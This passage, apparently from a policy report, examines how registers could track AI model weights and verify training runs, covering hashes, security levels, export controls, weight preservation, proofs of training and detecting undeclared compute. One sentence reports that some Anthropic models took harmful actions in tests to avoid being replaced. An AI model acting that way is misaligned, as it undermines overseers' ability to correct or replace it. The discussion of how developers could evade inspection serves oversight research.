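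The nearest equivalent to weighing a physical stock is measuring the data that leaves a building. The January 2025 export rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, similarly required holders to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, work out how much output it legitimately needed, and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the holder could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

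Copying a one-terabyte model out over six months would take about 63,000 bytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. A site used only for training might send less than that. If its logs recorded only 0.2 terabytes leaving in a month, an inspector could be fairly confident that nobody had taken the whole file over the network in that time, though somebody might have carried it out on a drive. The method is much weaker for a popular service, because a chatbot that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes daily, enough to hide four copies of its weights.

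### A hash as a register entry

A register can identify a file of weights without storing it, by recording its hash. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash or to work out a model's weights from their hash, so a developer could publish the hash without exposing the model.

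In a lawsuit it might work as follows:

1. On the day of release, the developer computes the hash and files it with the model's name and version. The register adds the date.
2. Two years later, someone claims that this version injured them, and the court orders the developer to produce the file.
3. An expert computes the hash of that file and compares it with the entry.

If the two hashes match, the court has exactly the file that the developer identified two years earlier. McKernon and colleagues' design would often give a judge only the version's name, so adding a hash would be an improvement, and it would take very little effort. At a gigabyte a second, a computer needs about 17 minutes to hash a terabyte, and a developer could automate the filing for every new version.

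But a match proves little else. Ten copies of a file have the same hash as one, so the entry does not show whether other copies exist. It also does not show how the developer trained the model or whether the public service was running that file, since a dishonest developer could have filed the hash of a decoy.

Any change to a file of model weights changes its hash, which makes the hash good evidence in court but nearly useless for finding stolen weights. A thief could evade a police search for a registered hash by changing one number in the file. Companies also often change the hash for innocent reasons, when they fine-tune a model, store its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster, or convert the file to another format.

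Only someone with access to the file can check it against the register, which means a court, an auditor or a business that runs its own copy. A hospital that uses a model over the internet never sees the file. The authority would also struggle to enforce the duty by itself, because it cannot tell a false hash from a true one without the file. The law could treat a developer that cannot produce a matching file as if it had made a false entry. A developer that deleted the file or filed a decoy would then gain nothing by claiming to have lost the original.

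### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a holder should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
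| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The paper recommended protective measures for each level. It also identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the paper.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national effort to reach SL5, the top of the scale. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first standard for data centres that aim at that level. They describe SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most determined state attackers.

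As with the certificates in SB 1047, a register would do better to record facts, such as the security measures, the assessor and the date of the assessment, than to list a security level such as "SL3" for each developer. A level is partly a forecast about an attack that has not happened. An assessor can check whether two people must approve each transfer of weights, but it is much harder to judge whether the whole arrangement would defeat a foreign intelligence agency. A lack of known thefts is weak evidence, because the holder may have missed one. Insurers would like the register to list a level, but they could draw their own conclusions about it from the recorded facts.

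The January 2025 export rule took roughly this approach. Operators of approved data centres had to keep the most advanced closed weights on machines that no other organisation used, and vet anyone who could enter the site unescorted. An accredited outside assessor had to attest each year that the data centre met federal security standards. The operator had to make the attestation available to the Commerce Department, which could also inspect records and premises. An operator that broke the rules could lose its approved status. This is stronger than anything in the state laws because it combines a regular outside check with a serious penalty. The rule gave customers and insurers no right to see the attestation, but they could have asked for it in a contract.

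Security rules also have to cover every holder. A developer may reach SL4 in its own data centres and then give a copy of the weights to a partner at SL2, where they are easier to steal. To enforce minimum security, the authority therefore needs at least a simple register of holders so that it knows whom to assess.

Even perfect custody of weights would not protect the techniques and know-how behind a model, which thieves also want. RAND's follow-up report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) describes 44 ways to steal them and proposes five more security levels. Unlike weights, this knowledge is not kept in a single file that can be guarded, and an employee can sometimes pass it on in a short conversation. Someone who learned a developer's methods could train a similar model without ever appearing in a register as a holder of the original weights.

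### Export controls on weights

The January 2025 rule was the first American export control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights, and officials would presume against granting a licence. The rule also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips. Companies based in certain favoured countries could receive weights without a licence if they met conditions on where and how they stored them.

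The rule required companies to report more about chips than about model weights. Operators of approved data centres had to send Commerce a count of their advanced chips twice a year, including any that had been lost, damaged, moved or resold. The rule required no similar count of copies of weights. A company that sent chips to a favoured country under the licence exception had to obtain a signed certificate from the recipient and, for large quantities, file it with Commerce. A company that sent weights under the same exception had to keep records but did not have to file a certificate. Officials could hardly have built a list of who held weights from the reports the rule required.

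Enforcement would have been difficult in any case, because customs officers cannot inspect a file that crosses a border in 13 minutes. The rule was meant to enlist cloud companies. If they helped train a covered model for a foreign customer, they were to treat export of the weights as a substantial risk and ask the customer about its plans. Even if the customer lied, the cloud company would at least know that a large run had taken place.

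None of this was ever tried, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. It concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the duty stayed in the official text for 18 months after the government had said it would not enforce it.

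Meanwhile, Commerce had used its export powers much more drastically. On 12 June 2026 it wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both models for every customer. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

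The customers who lost access had never held the weights. They sent questions to Anthropic's machines and received answers, and Commerce had said for years that this kind of use was not an export. Commerce's new position is novel, according to Mondaq's analysis, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it. If the courts accept Commerce's view, a government could control a model without controlling, or even knowing, who has copies of the weights.

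The letter was also a poor public record. It never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out. A business deciding whether to build a product on Fable 5 could not have looked up the restriction in any official list. A register of licences and suspensions, with dates and model names, would be useful to customers and foreign governments even if it omitted the reasons.

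Licensing may also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. A register that recorded transfers without forbidding them would probably be easier to defend, although American courts sometimes limit compulsory disclosure too.

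### Keeping old weights

Most arguments for deposit are based on the worry that a developer will delete a model that somebody later needs. If the file has been deleted, a hash of it is useless to a court.

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as more than he had seen from any other developer. He wanted Anthropic to go further, towards keeping old models accessible.

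Anthropic's main reasons for preserving model weights do not concern courts. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company says that some of its models took harmful actions in tests to avoid being replaced. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions users who value a particular model, limits on research, and the possible welfare of the models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process.

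Storing a terabyte of model weights costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices, so storage is not an obstacle to keeping them. Keeping a model available to customers costs more because it ties up expensive chips.

The company's promise to keep the weights file has three weaknesses as a record for outsiders. It is voluntary, so an insurer or claimant would have trouble enforcing it unless it also appeared in a contract. It could lapse if the company closed, which is when creditors and claimants would most want to find the file. Outsiders also have no obvious way to check that the file still exists.

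A register could check that a developer still holds the weights it registered without taking a copy. The developer would divide a one-terabyte file into a million pieces of one megabyte and file a hash of each, totalling 32 megabytes. From time to time, an official would choose 300 pieces at random and check them against the filed hashes. If the developer had lost or altered 1% of the pieces, the chance that all 300 would match is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The official could do the test on the developer's premises, so the weights would not leave the building.

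### The case against deposit

Full deposit increases the risk of theft because the depository holds another copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each site with a copy has an independent 2% chance each year of having it stolen. A developer with two sites then has a total annual risk of about 4%, and adding a depository raises it to about 5.9%. A depository that served ten developers would also hold ten models in one place, so a foreign intelligence agency would put far more effort into stealing from it than from any one developer.

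The usual reply to the objection about theft is encryption. The developer deposits an encrypted copy of the weights and gives the key to a different body, so a thief would have to steal from both. If each body has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02). This answers most of the objection, provided that the two bodies are separate and do not, for example, rent space from the same cloud company.

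Dividing control of the weights between two bodies does less to prevent seizure, because a government can order two bodies in its own country to cooperate as easily as one. A statute that limits release to court orders lasts only until the legislature amends it. Defenders of deposit could fairly answer that a government able to compel the developer has little need of a depository. In June 2026, Commerce stopped two models within hours without possessing the weights of either. But a state that held the weights could also run the model for its own purposes after the developer had refused. Foreign developers in particular would have good reason to keep their best models out of a country that demanded copies.

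Compulsory deposit of every large model seems to have more drawbacks than benefits while the developer is in business and can show that it still has the file. The case for deposit is stronger when a developer closes or wants to delete a model that is the subject of a claim. A law could require deposit only then, when the model would often be older and so a less attractive target. Until then, the register would need only the hashes.

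### When the weights are public

All of these records rest on the assumption that few people have the weights. Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download them, so a list of holders is hopeless and minimum security requirements make no sense. Alibaba's Qwen family of open models has passed a billion downloads, according to National Law Review. The January 2025 rule expressly exempted intentional publication, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India could have given them to the whole world without one.

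Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. Chips are one candidate, since they can be counted even when weights cannot. The rule that abolished the control on weights in November 2026 also required a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

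Supporters of custody records can also reply that many of the most capable models are still closed, and that a record is useful for as long as the weights stay private. That seems right, but an entry can suddenly become obsolete if the weights are published or leaked, so the register should include the date they became public. An insurer would want that date to know when cover against theft stopped serving a purpose, and a court might need it to decide whether a defendant could have obtained the model lawfully.

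Hashes become more useful once model weights are published, because far more people can check them. A hospital that downloads an open model can compare the file with the registered hash to find out whether someone has tampered with it. If the hospital then fine-tunes the model, its version will have a different hash, so it will have to record which published file it started from.

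## Checking a training record by technical means

A hash identifies a file of weights, but it doesn't show how the developer made the file. To check an entry about training, such as the amount of computation used, an inspector needs evidence from the run itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a plan for collecting that evidence, and many later proposals build on it. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.)

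### From a chip to a training transcript

Shavit's plan would let a government check large runs by its own companies, or by another country. It has five steps:

1. A group of governments keeps a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting from the few factories that make them.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in software, copies the part of the model then in the chip's memory and records a hash of the copy.
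3. The developer keeps a *training transcript* for each run. This contains the settings, the data in the order used, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer produces the matching transcript, and the inspectors test whether the training it describes would have led to those weights.

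If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can work out the size of the run from it and compare the result with the register. To protect trade secrets, the developer would at first hand over only hashes of the transcript. It would later load the real files onto a "trusted cluster", an offline set of computers that both sides trust. The inspectors would learn whether the tests run there succeeded, but would not see the files.

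Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, because they need to find only one that took part in the run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and spends a year on 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP of forbidden training. At full speed this occupies about 4,000 chips, or 4% of them. If each chip records a hash about once every ten days, the chance that it recorded at least one in the past month is 95%. Inspecting one random chip therefore reveals the run with a probability of 0.04 × 0.95, or 3.8%. The chance that 60 inspections over the year reveal it is

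1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%

Shavit counts only computation beyond the legal limit, because a hash from earlier in the run could equally belong to a smaller, permitted one.

The plan assumes that the most advanced models still need large numbers of specialised chips, that the directory is complete, and that owners cannot alter a chip's firmware without leaving marks an inspector would notice. It also assumes that inspectors can tell a genuine transcript from a forged one, which Shavit left as an open problem. Many chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Some chips would also need an exemption because they do other work, such as climate modelling, that firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training.

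Neither New York's law nor the European Commission's guidelines appear to require such a transcript. A regulator could at least ask developers to file a hash of the transcript in the register at the end of each run, so that any later change to the transcript could be detected.

### Re-running part of the training

Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much computation as the original. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run. One proposed use was settling disputes over who trained a model, since the real developer would have the intermediate checkpoints and a thief would normally have only the final weights.

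The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. The two will not match exactly, because chips introduce small numerical differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance. If that distance is too small, honest developers will fail the test, and if it is too large, false records will pass. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could specify acceptable values.

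The verifier also has to check where training started. Most large models begin as random numbers, which the verifier can test statistically. If a developer started from an existing model, that model's training needs its own proof. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model could therefore prove its own training but not the model's earlier history.

Jia and colleagues would re-run the segments in which the weights changed most. Choosing segments at random has the advantage that the chance of missing a false one is easy to calculate. Suppose 5% of the segments in a transcript are false and a re-run always exposes a false segment. The chance that 60 random checks find at least one is

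1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If only 1% of the segments are false, the same 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 checks.

The amount of computation these checks require depends on how often the developer saved a checkpoint. If the developer divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal segments, re-running 60 of them would take 6% of the original computation. With 10,000 segments, re-running 60 would take 0.6%, which a thousand H100-class chips running at 40% of peak speed could do in about three weeks. But the developer would then have to store 10,000 checkpoints. At one terabyte each and a few hundred dollars per terabyte per year, storage would cost a few million dollars a year, and more if the checkpoints included the extra values needed to resume training. This seems affordable for a run that cost $167 million, especially if the law required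 storage for only a year or two.

Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could forge some early proofs of this kind.

### Testing the list of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to make forgery harder. They assumed a developer that knew the true history of its model and was willing to spend more on a false transcript than on the original training.

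One tool stops the developer from choosing the order of the training data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines both the random starting weights and the order of training. Changing a single bit of the data gives a different seed and a completely different order. It would therefore be very hard for a developer to train on one dataset and then present another that fits the same checkpoints.

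Another tool uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the text being tested

For example, suppose the model's error is 3.00 on both kinds of text before a segment of training. Afterwards it is 2.90 on the segment's text and 2.98 on unseen text, so memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.08. If the developer had never used the text it listed, inspectors would see no such rise. Inspectors can apply this test to every segment because it only requires running the model, which takes much less computation than training it. With a 1% sample of the data, Choi and colleagues' new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

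Researchers tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested memorisation on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. In the GPT-2 experiments, the memorisation test could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data. It could not detect undeclared data, because inspectors cannot test text they do not know about. Re-running the training segment did reveal undeclared data.

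A developer could understate its FLOP by leaving out some of its training data, as in the earlier example where it declared 1.5 × 10^13 of its 2 × 10^13 tokens. If it had spread the missing quarter evenly through the run, the record of every segment would be false, and re-running any one of them would probably expose it. If it had put all the missing text in a few segments, the weights would probably have changed unusually fast there, which would show inspectors which segments to check. Small additions to a few segments could still go undetected. They would hardly affect the total computation, but they could matter to a court looking for one copyrighted book.

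A bigger gap is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training. Nobody can fix the order of that data in advance, so the seed-based protection does not work. New York and the European Union both count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, so these tools could verify only part of the total. The largest model in the experiments was also about a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter model used as an example here.

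Even so, re-running could greatly strengthen the deterrent against false entries. For the $10 million lie in the first section, raising the chance of detection from one in five to 95% would cut the fines and other losses needed to deter it from $50 million to about $10.5 million. But the 95% applies only to runs that somebody inspects. An authority that inspected one run in five would have a 19% chance (0.2 × 0.95) of catching a liar, which is no better than before.

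### Proofs that hide the weights and data

Instead of showing its files to an inspector, a developer could supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly but doesn't reveal the private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights and data much like a hash does. It then turns the computation into a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without trusting an inspector or a chip maker.

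The problem is that producing the proof takes a great deal of computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews VeriLoRA, a system that produces proofs for a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took between 122 and 249 seconds on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a full training run that cost $167 million, the proof would cost about $167 billion.

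Proofs are slow partly because AI chips get their speed from using short, imprecise numbers, while a proof requires exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fitted on one chip only because the software processed the layers one at a time.

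Researchers have still made considerable progress. In March 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* described proofs of training as feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models", and one of its examples was a network with 10 million parameters. The models in the VeriLoRA tests were hundreds of times larger, but VeriLoRA trains only the add-on, so the comparison overstates its advantage.

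*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving how well a finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the developer has committed to the weights, and the developer then proves the committed model's score on them. This order prevents the developer from training the model on the questions, as a company could under China's test, where it writes its own. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues measured these operations separately, so a complete audit would probably take longer.

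Liang and colleagues' method could make the test results in a register much more reliable, and an insurer or a foreign government could check a result without seeing the weights. But the method does not establish how much computation or what data the developer used for training, even though they call it a proof of training.

Courts may be more interested in ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to a dataset and proves once that its weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later ask questions about the data, such as whether it included a certain book, and the developer proves each answer without releasing the rest of the data. A frontier developer could not afford the initial proof at present, because it covers the training itself.

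Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a public service used the registered model, which hashes cannot do. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes. At that speed, a hospital might pay for an occasional check, but not for a proof of every answer.

### Trusted hardware

Some AI chips already offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data hidden while the chip processes them and lets the chip sign a statement of which program it ran. The chip runs ordinary training code, so this method is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. Xia and colleagues point out that anyone relying on the statement has to trust the chip's maker and the security of its design. An American insurer might well accept this, but the Chinese government would probably be reluctant to rely on a statement signed by an American chip.

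*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest study of how rival governments might solve this problem. It describes two ways to produce trustworthy commitments to everything a data centre computes. One uses the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other adds devices to the data centre's network to record commitments to all its traffic. In both cases, the developer would later reveal the actual data inside a neutral data centre that the governments had built and secured together. Computers there would check the data against the commitments and test whether the developer had followed the rules, and only the results would leave the building.

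Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They think new network devices might take only several months of focused work, whereas new security features on chips would take years to design and deploy widely. They acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of the network approach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since proposed a schematic design for such a device. The device would capture network traffic so that an operator could show it had run no undeclared work on its cluster.

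The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What stays hidden | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments and testing memorisation (Choi and colleagues) | Nothing, unless the check takes place on a trusted cluster | 124 million parameters for the full method; a billion for memorisation tests | 1.3% of training for the new tests, plus the re-runs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | Weights and data | 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the original step |
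| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | Weights and training data | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Trusted hardware | Weights and data, if the chip is secure | There seems to be no public test on a frontier training run | Fast, but there seems to be no public figure for a frontier run |

Re-running random segments of a large training run on a trusted cluster looks like the most practical way to check it over the next few years. The compute required is manageable, and inspectors could start with existing chips if developers kept the right records.

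### Runs that nobody declared

A developer could prove every detail of one registered run and carry out another elsewhere without registering it. To find the unregistered run, an authority has to know how much computing capacity exists and what its owners use it for.

Chips are much easier to count than weights, because nobody can copy them. For a known group of chips, an inspector can use a version of the nuclear accounts:

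chip-days available = declared training + other declared work + idle time

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the size of the smallest cluster reportable under President Biden's order. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster would reach New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. That is 2.9 million chip-days, or about 8% of the 36.5 million available in a year. If the developer cannot explain how it used 8% of its yearly capacity, it could have carried out an undeclared run above the threshold. Inspectors would also have to check the declared uses, because a developer could describe training as work for customers.

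These accounts are useful only if the authority knows about the chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million. Knowing who owns a chip may not reveal where it is, though. The data centres Epoch had located held only about 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for the largest sites.

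The number of chips also determines how many inspectors Shavit's plan would need. In 2023 Shavit calculated that detecting an illegal run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With 20.2 million such chips, the plan would need about 470 inspectors, still a small number for an international agency.

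Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and need so much cooling. The following table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for H100-class chips with the time each site would need at 40% of peak speed.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Difficult to conceal |
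| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days | Cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | Fits inside a 12-metre container |

To pass New York's threshold within nine months, a developer would therefore need a site that satellites could probably find. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a site with a few thousand chips would be enough. A developer might also split a run across several small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to look for small data centres as well as large ones.

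The 10 MW limit for satellite detection is uncertain because it comes from a single analysis of public images, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an owner determined to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the authority needs the electricity company's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start with sales records from chip makers and distributors. It also suggests that inspectors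 might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly turned one into a data centre.

For an ordinary national register, chip sales records seem the best place to start. A government can require them from a few large companies, and they come from someone other than the developer. The government could then ask any buyer of several thousand chips where the chips were and what they were used for.

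### Customers of cloud companies

Developers can rent chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. From those records, a company could calculate that a customer who rented 20,000 H100-class chips for 145 days had enough capacity for a run of 10^26 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. It could do this without looking at the customer's model or data.

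The calculation gives only the largest run the customer could have carried out. The customer might instead have used the chips to serve a finished model or to run hundreds of small experiments. A report from the cloud company would therefore be a reason to question the customer, who could answer with a transcript.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven included a register of chip locations, but only two required computing providers to check who their customers were. Customer checks deserve more attention, because a chip register would list the cloud company as the owner without showing who had used the chips.

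The authority would also have to combine reports from different companies. A customer that rented 50,000 chips from each of two providers for 29 days could reach 10^26 FLOP, while each provider saw only half of that. If both reported the customer under the same company number, the authority could add the two figures and look for a matching entry in the register.

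## What company, land, trial and pollution records show about legal effect

No AI register has run long enough for anyone to know how many of its entries are false. Records of clinical trials, companies, land and factory pollution go back much further, and researchers and officials have counted at least some of their errors. People who file these records can also gain by lying, and the law treats a false entry very differently for each type of record.

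### Clinical trials and claims fixed in advance

A trial of a heart drug can measure dozens of outcomes, including deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and weight. Researchers are supposed to judge the drug mainly by one of them, called the primary outcome. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever looks best. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to improve any one outcome significantly. If the researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one appears to improve is

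1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

Registration takes away this choice. The researchers enter their primary outcome in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the United States opened in 2000, and readers can later compare the entry with the published article. If the researchers registered deaths but wrote mainly about blood pressure, a reader can see that they changed the outcome, even without access to patients' records or much knowledge of the drug.

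*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded each trial with more than $500,000 a year. The table compares trials published before 2000 with later ones.

| | Before 2000 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
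| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant improvement in a measure of heart disease other than their primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have presented almost half of the trials as successes, not far below the earlier 57%. This is the study's best evidence that registration changed what researchers reported.

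But all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an effective treatment instead of a placebo, but they also note that approvals of new heart drugs have declined since about 1998. Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

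Eighteen of the study's 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so their researchers probably registered after starting the trial, though before publishing. An AI developer that filed its test plan the day before publishing could likewise already know every score, so a register of tests should require the plan before testing begins.

Fines are unlikely to explain the drop in positive results. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, US officials could not fine researchers for failing to report until a 2016 rule, and all 25 trials had been published by 2012. If registration did cause the drop, it was probably because readers could see if researchers had switched outcomes.

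The comparison with AI is close for safety tests, which Guha and colleagues want developers to register in advance. It is much weaker for training computation, because developers rarely publish a second figure to compare with the register.

### Trials with missing or conflicting results

Outsiders who compare a trial's register entry with its journal article often find differences. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for late-stage trials published in leading journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result differed. Some of these differences may be typing errors or later corrections, so 74% is not a rate of fraud, but a doctor should still be wary of relying on either record alone.

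Many trial results never reach the register. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in the register for 46%. Within five years, they had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81%.

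The US reporting law covers only certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, so these figures are not rates of lawbreaking. By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies, most of them outside the law's requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

Voluntary reporting can be far worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about nine in ten of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results in the US register. Only four of the 1,468 trials without results were subject to the US legal duty to report. World Health Organization standards called for results from the others too, but no law required researchers to post them. This is good evidence that a non-binding standard is not enough. It does not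 show how much better a legal duty would do, because there were almost no trials under one to compare.

*How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) proposed auditing who had reported and holding individual researchers accountable. Advance registration makes such an audit possible because an official with a list of trials that have started can work out which results are overdue. An AI register could allow the same check on training runs if developers filed one entry at the start and another at the end. The European notification duty provides the first entry for runs that developers expect to pass the threshold.

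### The UK company register

For many years Companies House, the UK's register of companies, accepted filings with little verification, so someone could form a company using a false name or a stranger's address. Between March 2024 and June 2026, officials removed 151,000 company addresses from the register to protect people from identity hijacking, according to the UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*.

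The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 changed this approach by giving officials powers to query and reject information, as Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) explains. Since 18 November 2025, the Act has also required directors and the people who control companies to prove who they are. They can do this through a government app, by answering security questions online, at a post office, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant.

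New directors need a personal code from this identity check before a company can appoint them. Existing directors had up to a year, depending on when their company filed its annual confirmation statement. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had given Companies House their verified identity (Geary, *Millions of directors still unverified*, 2026). By 11 November, 12.18 million appointments, 83% of those on the register, had a verified identity (ABC Money, *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks*, 2026).

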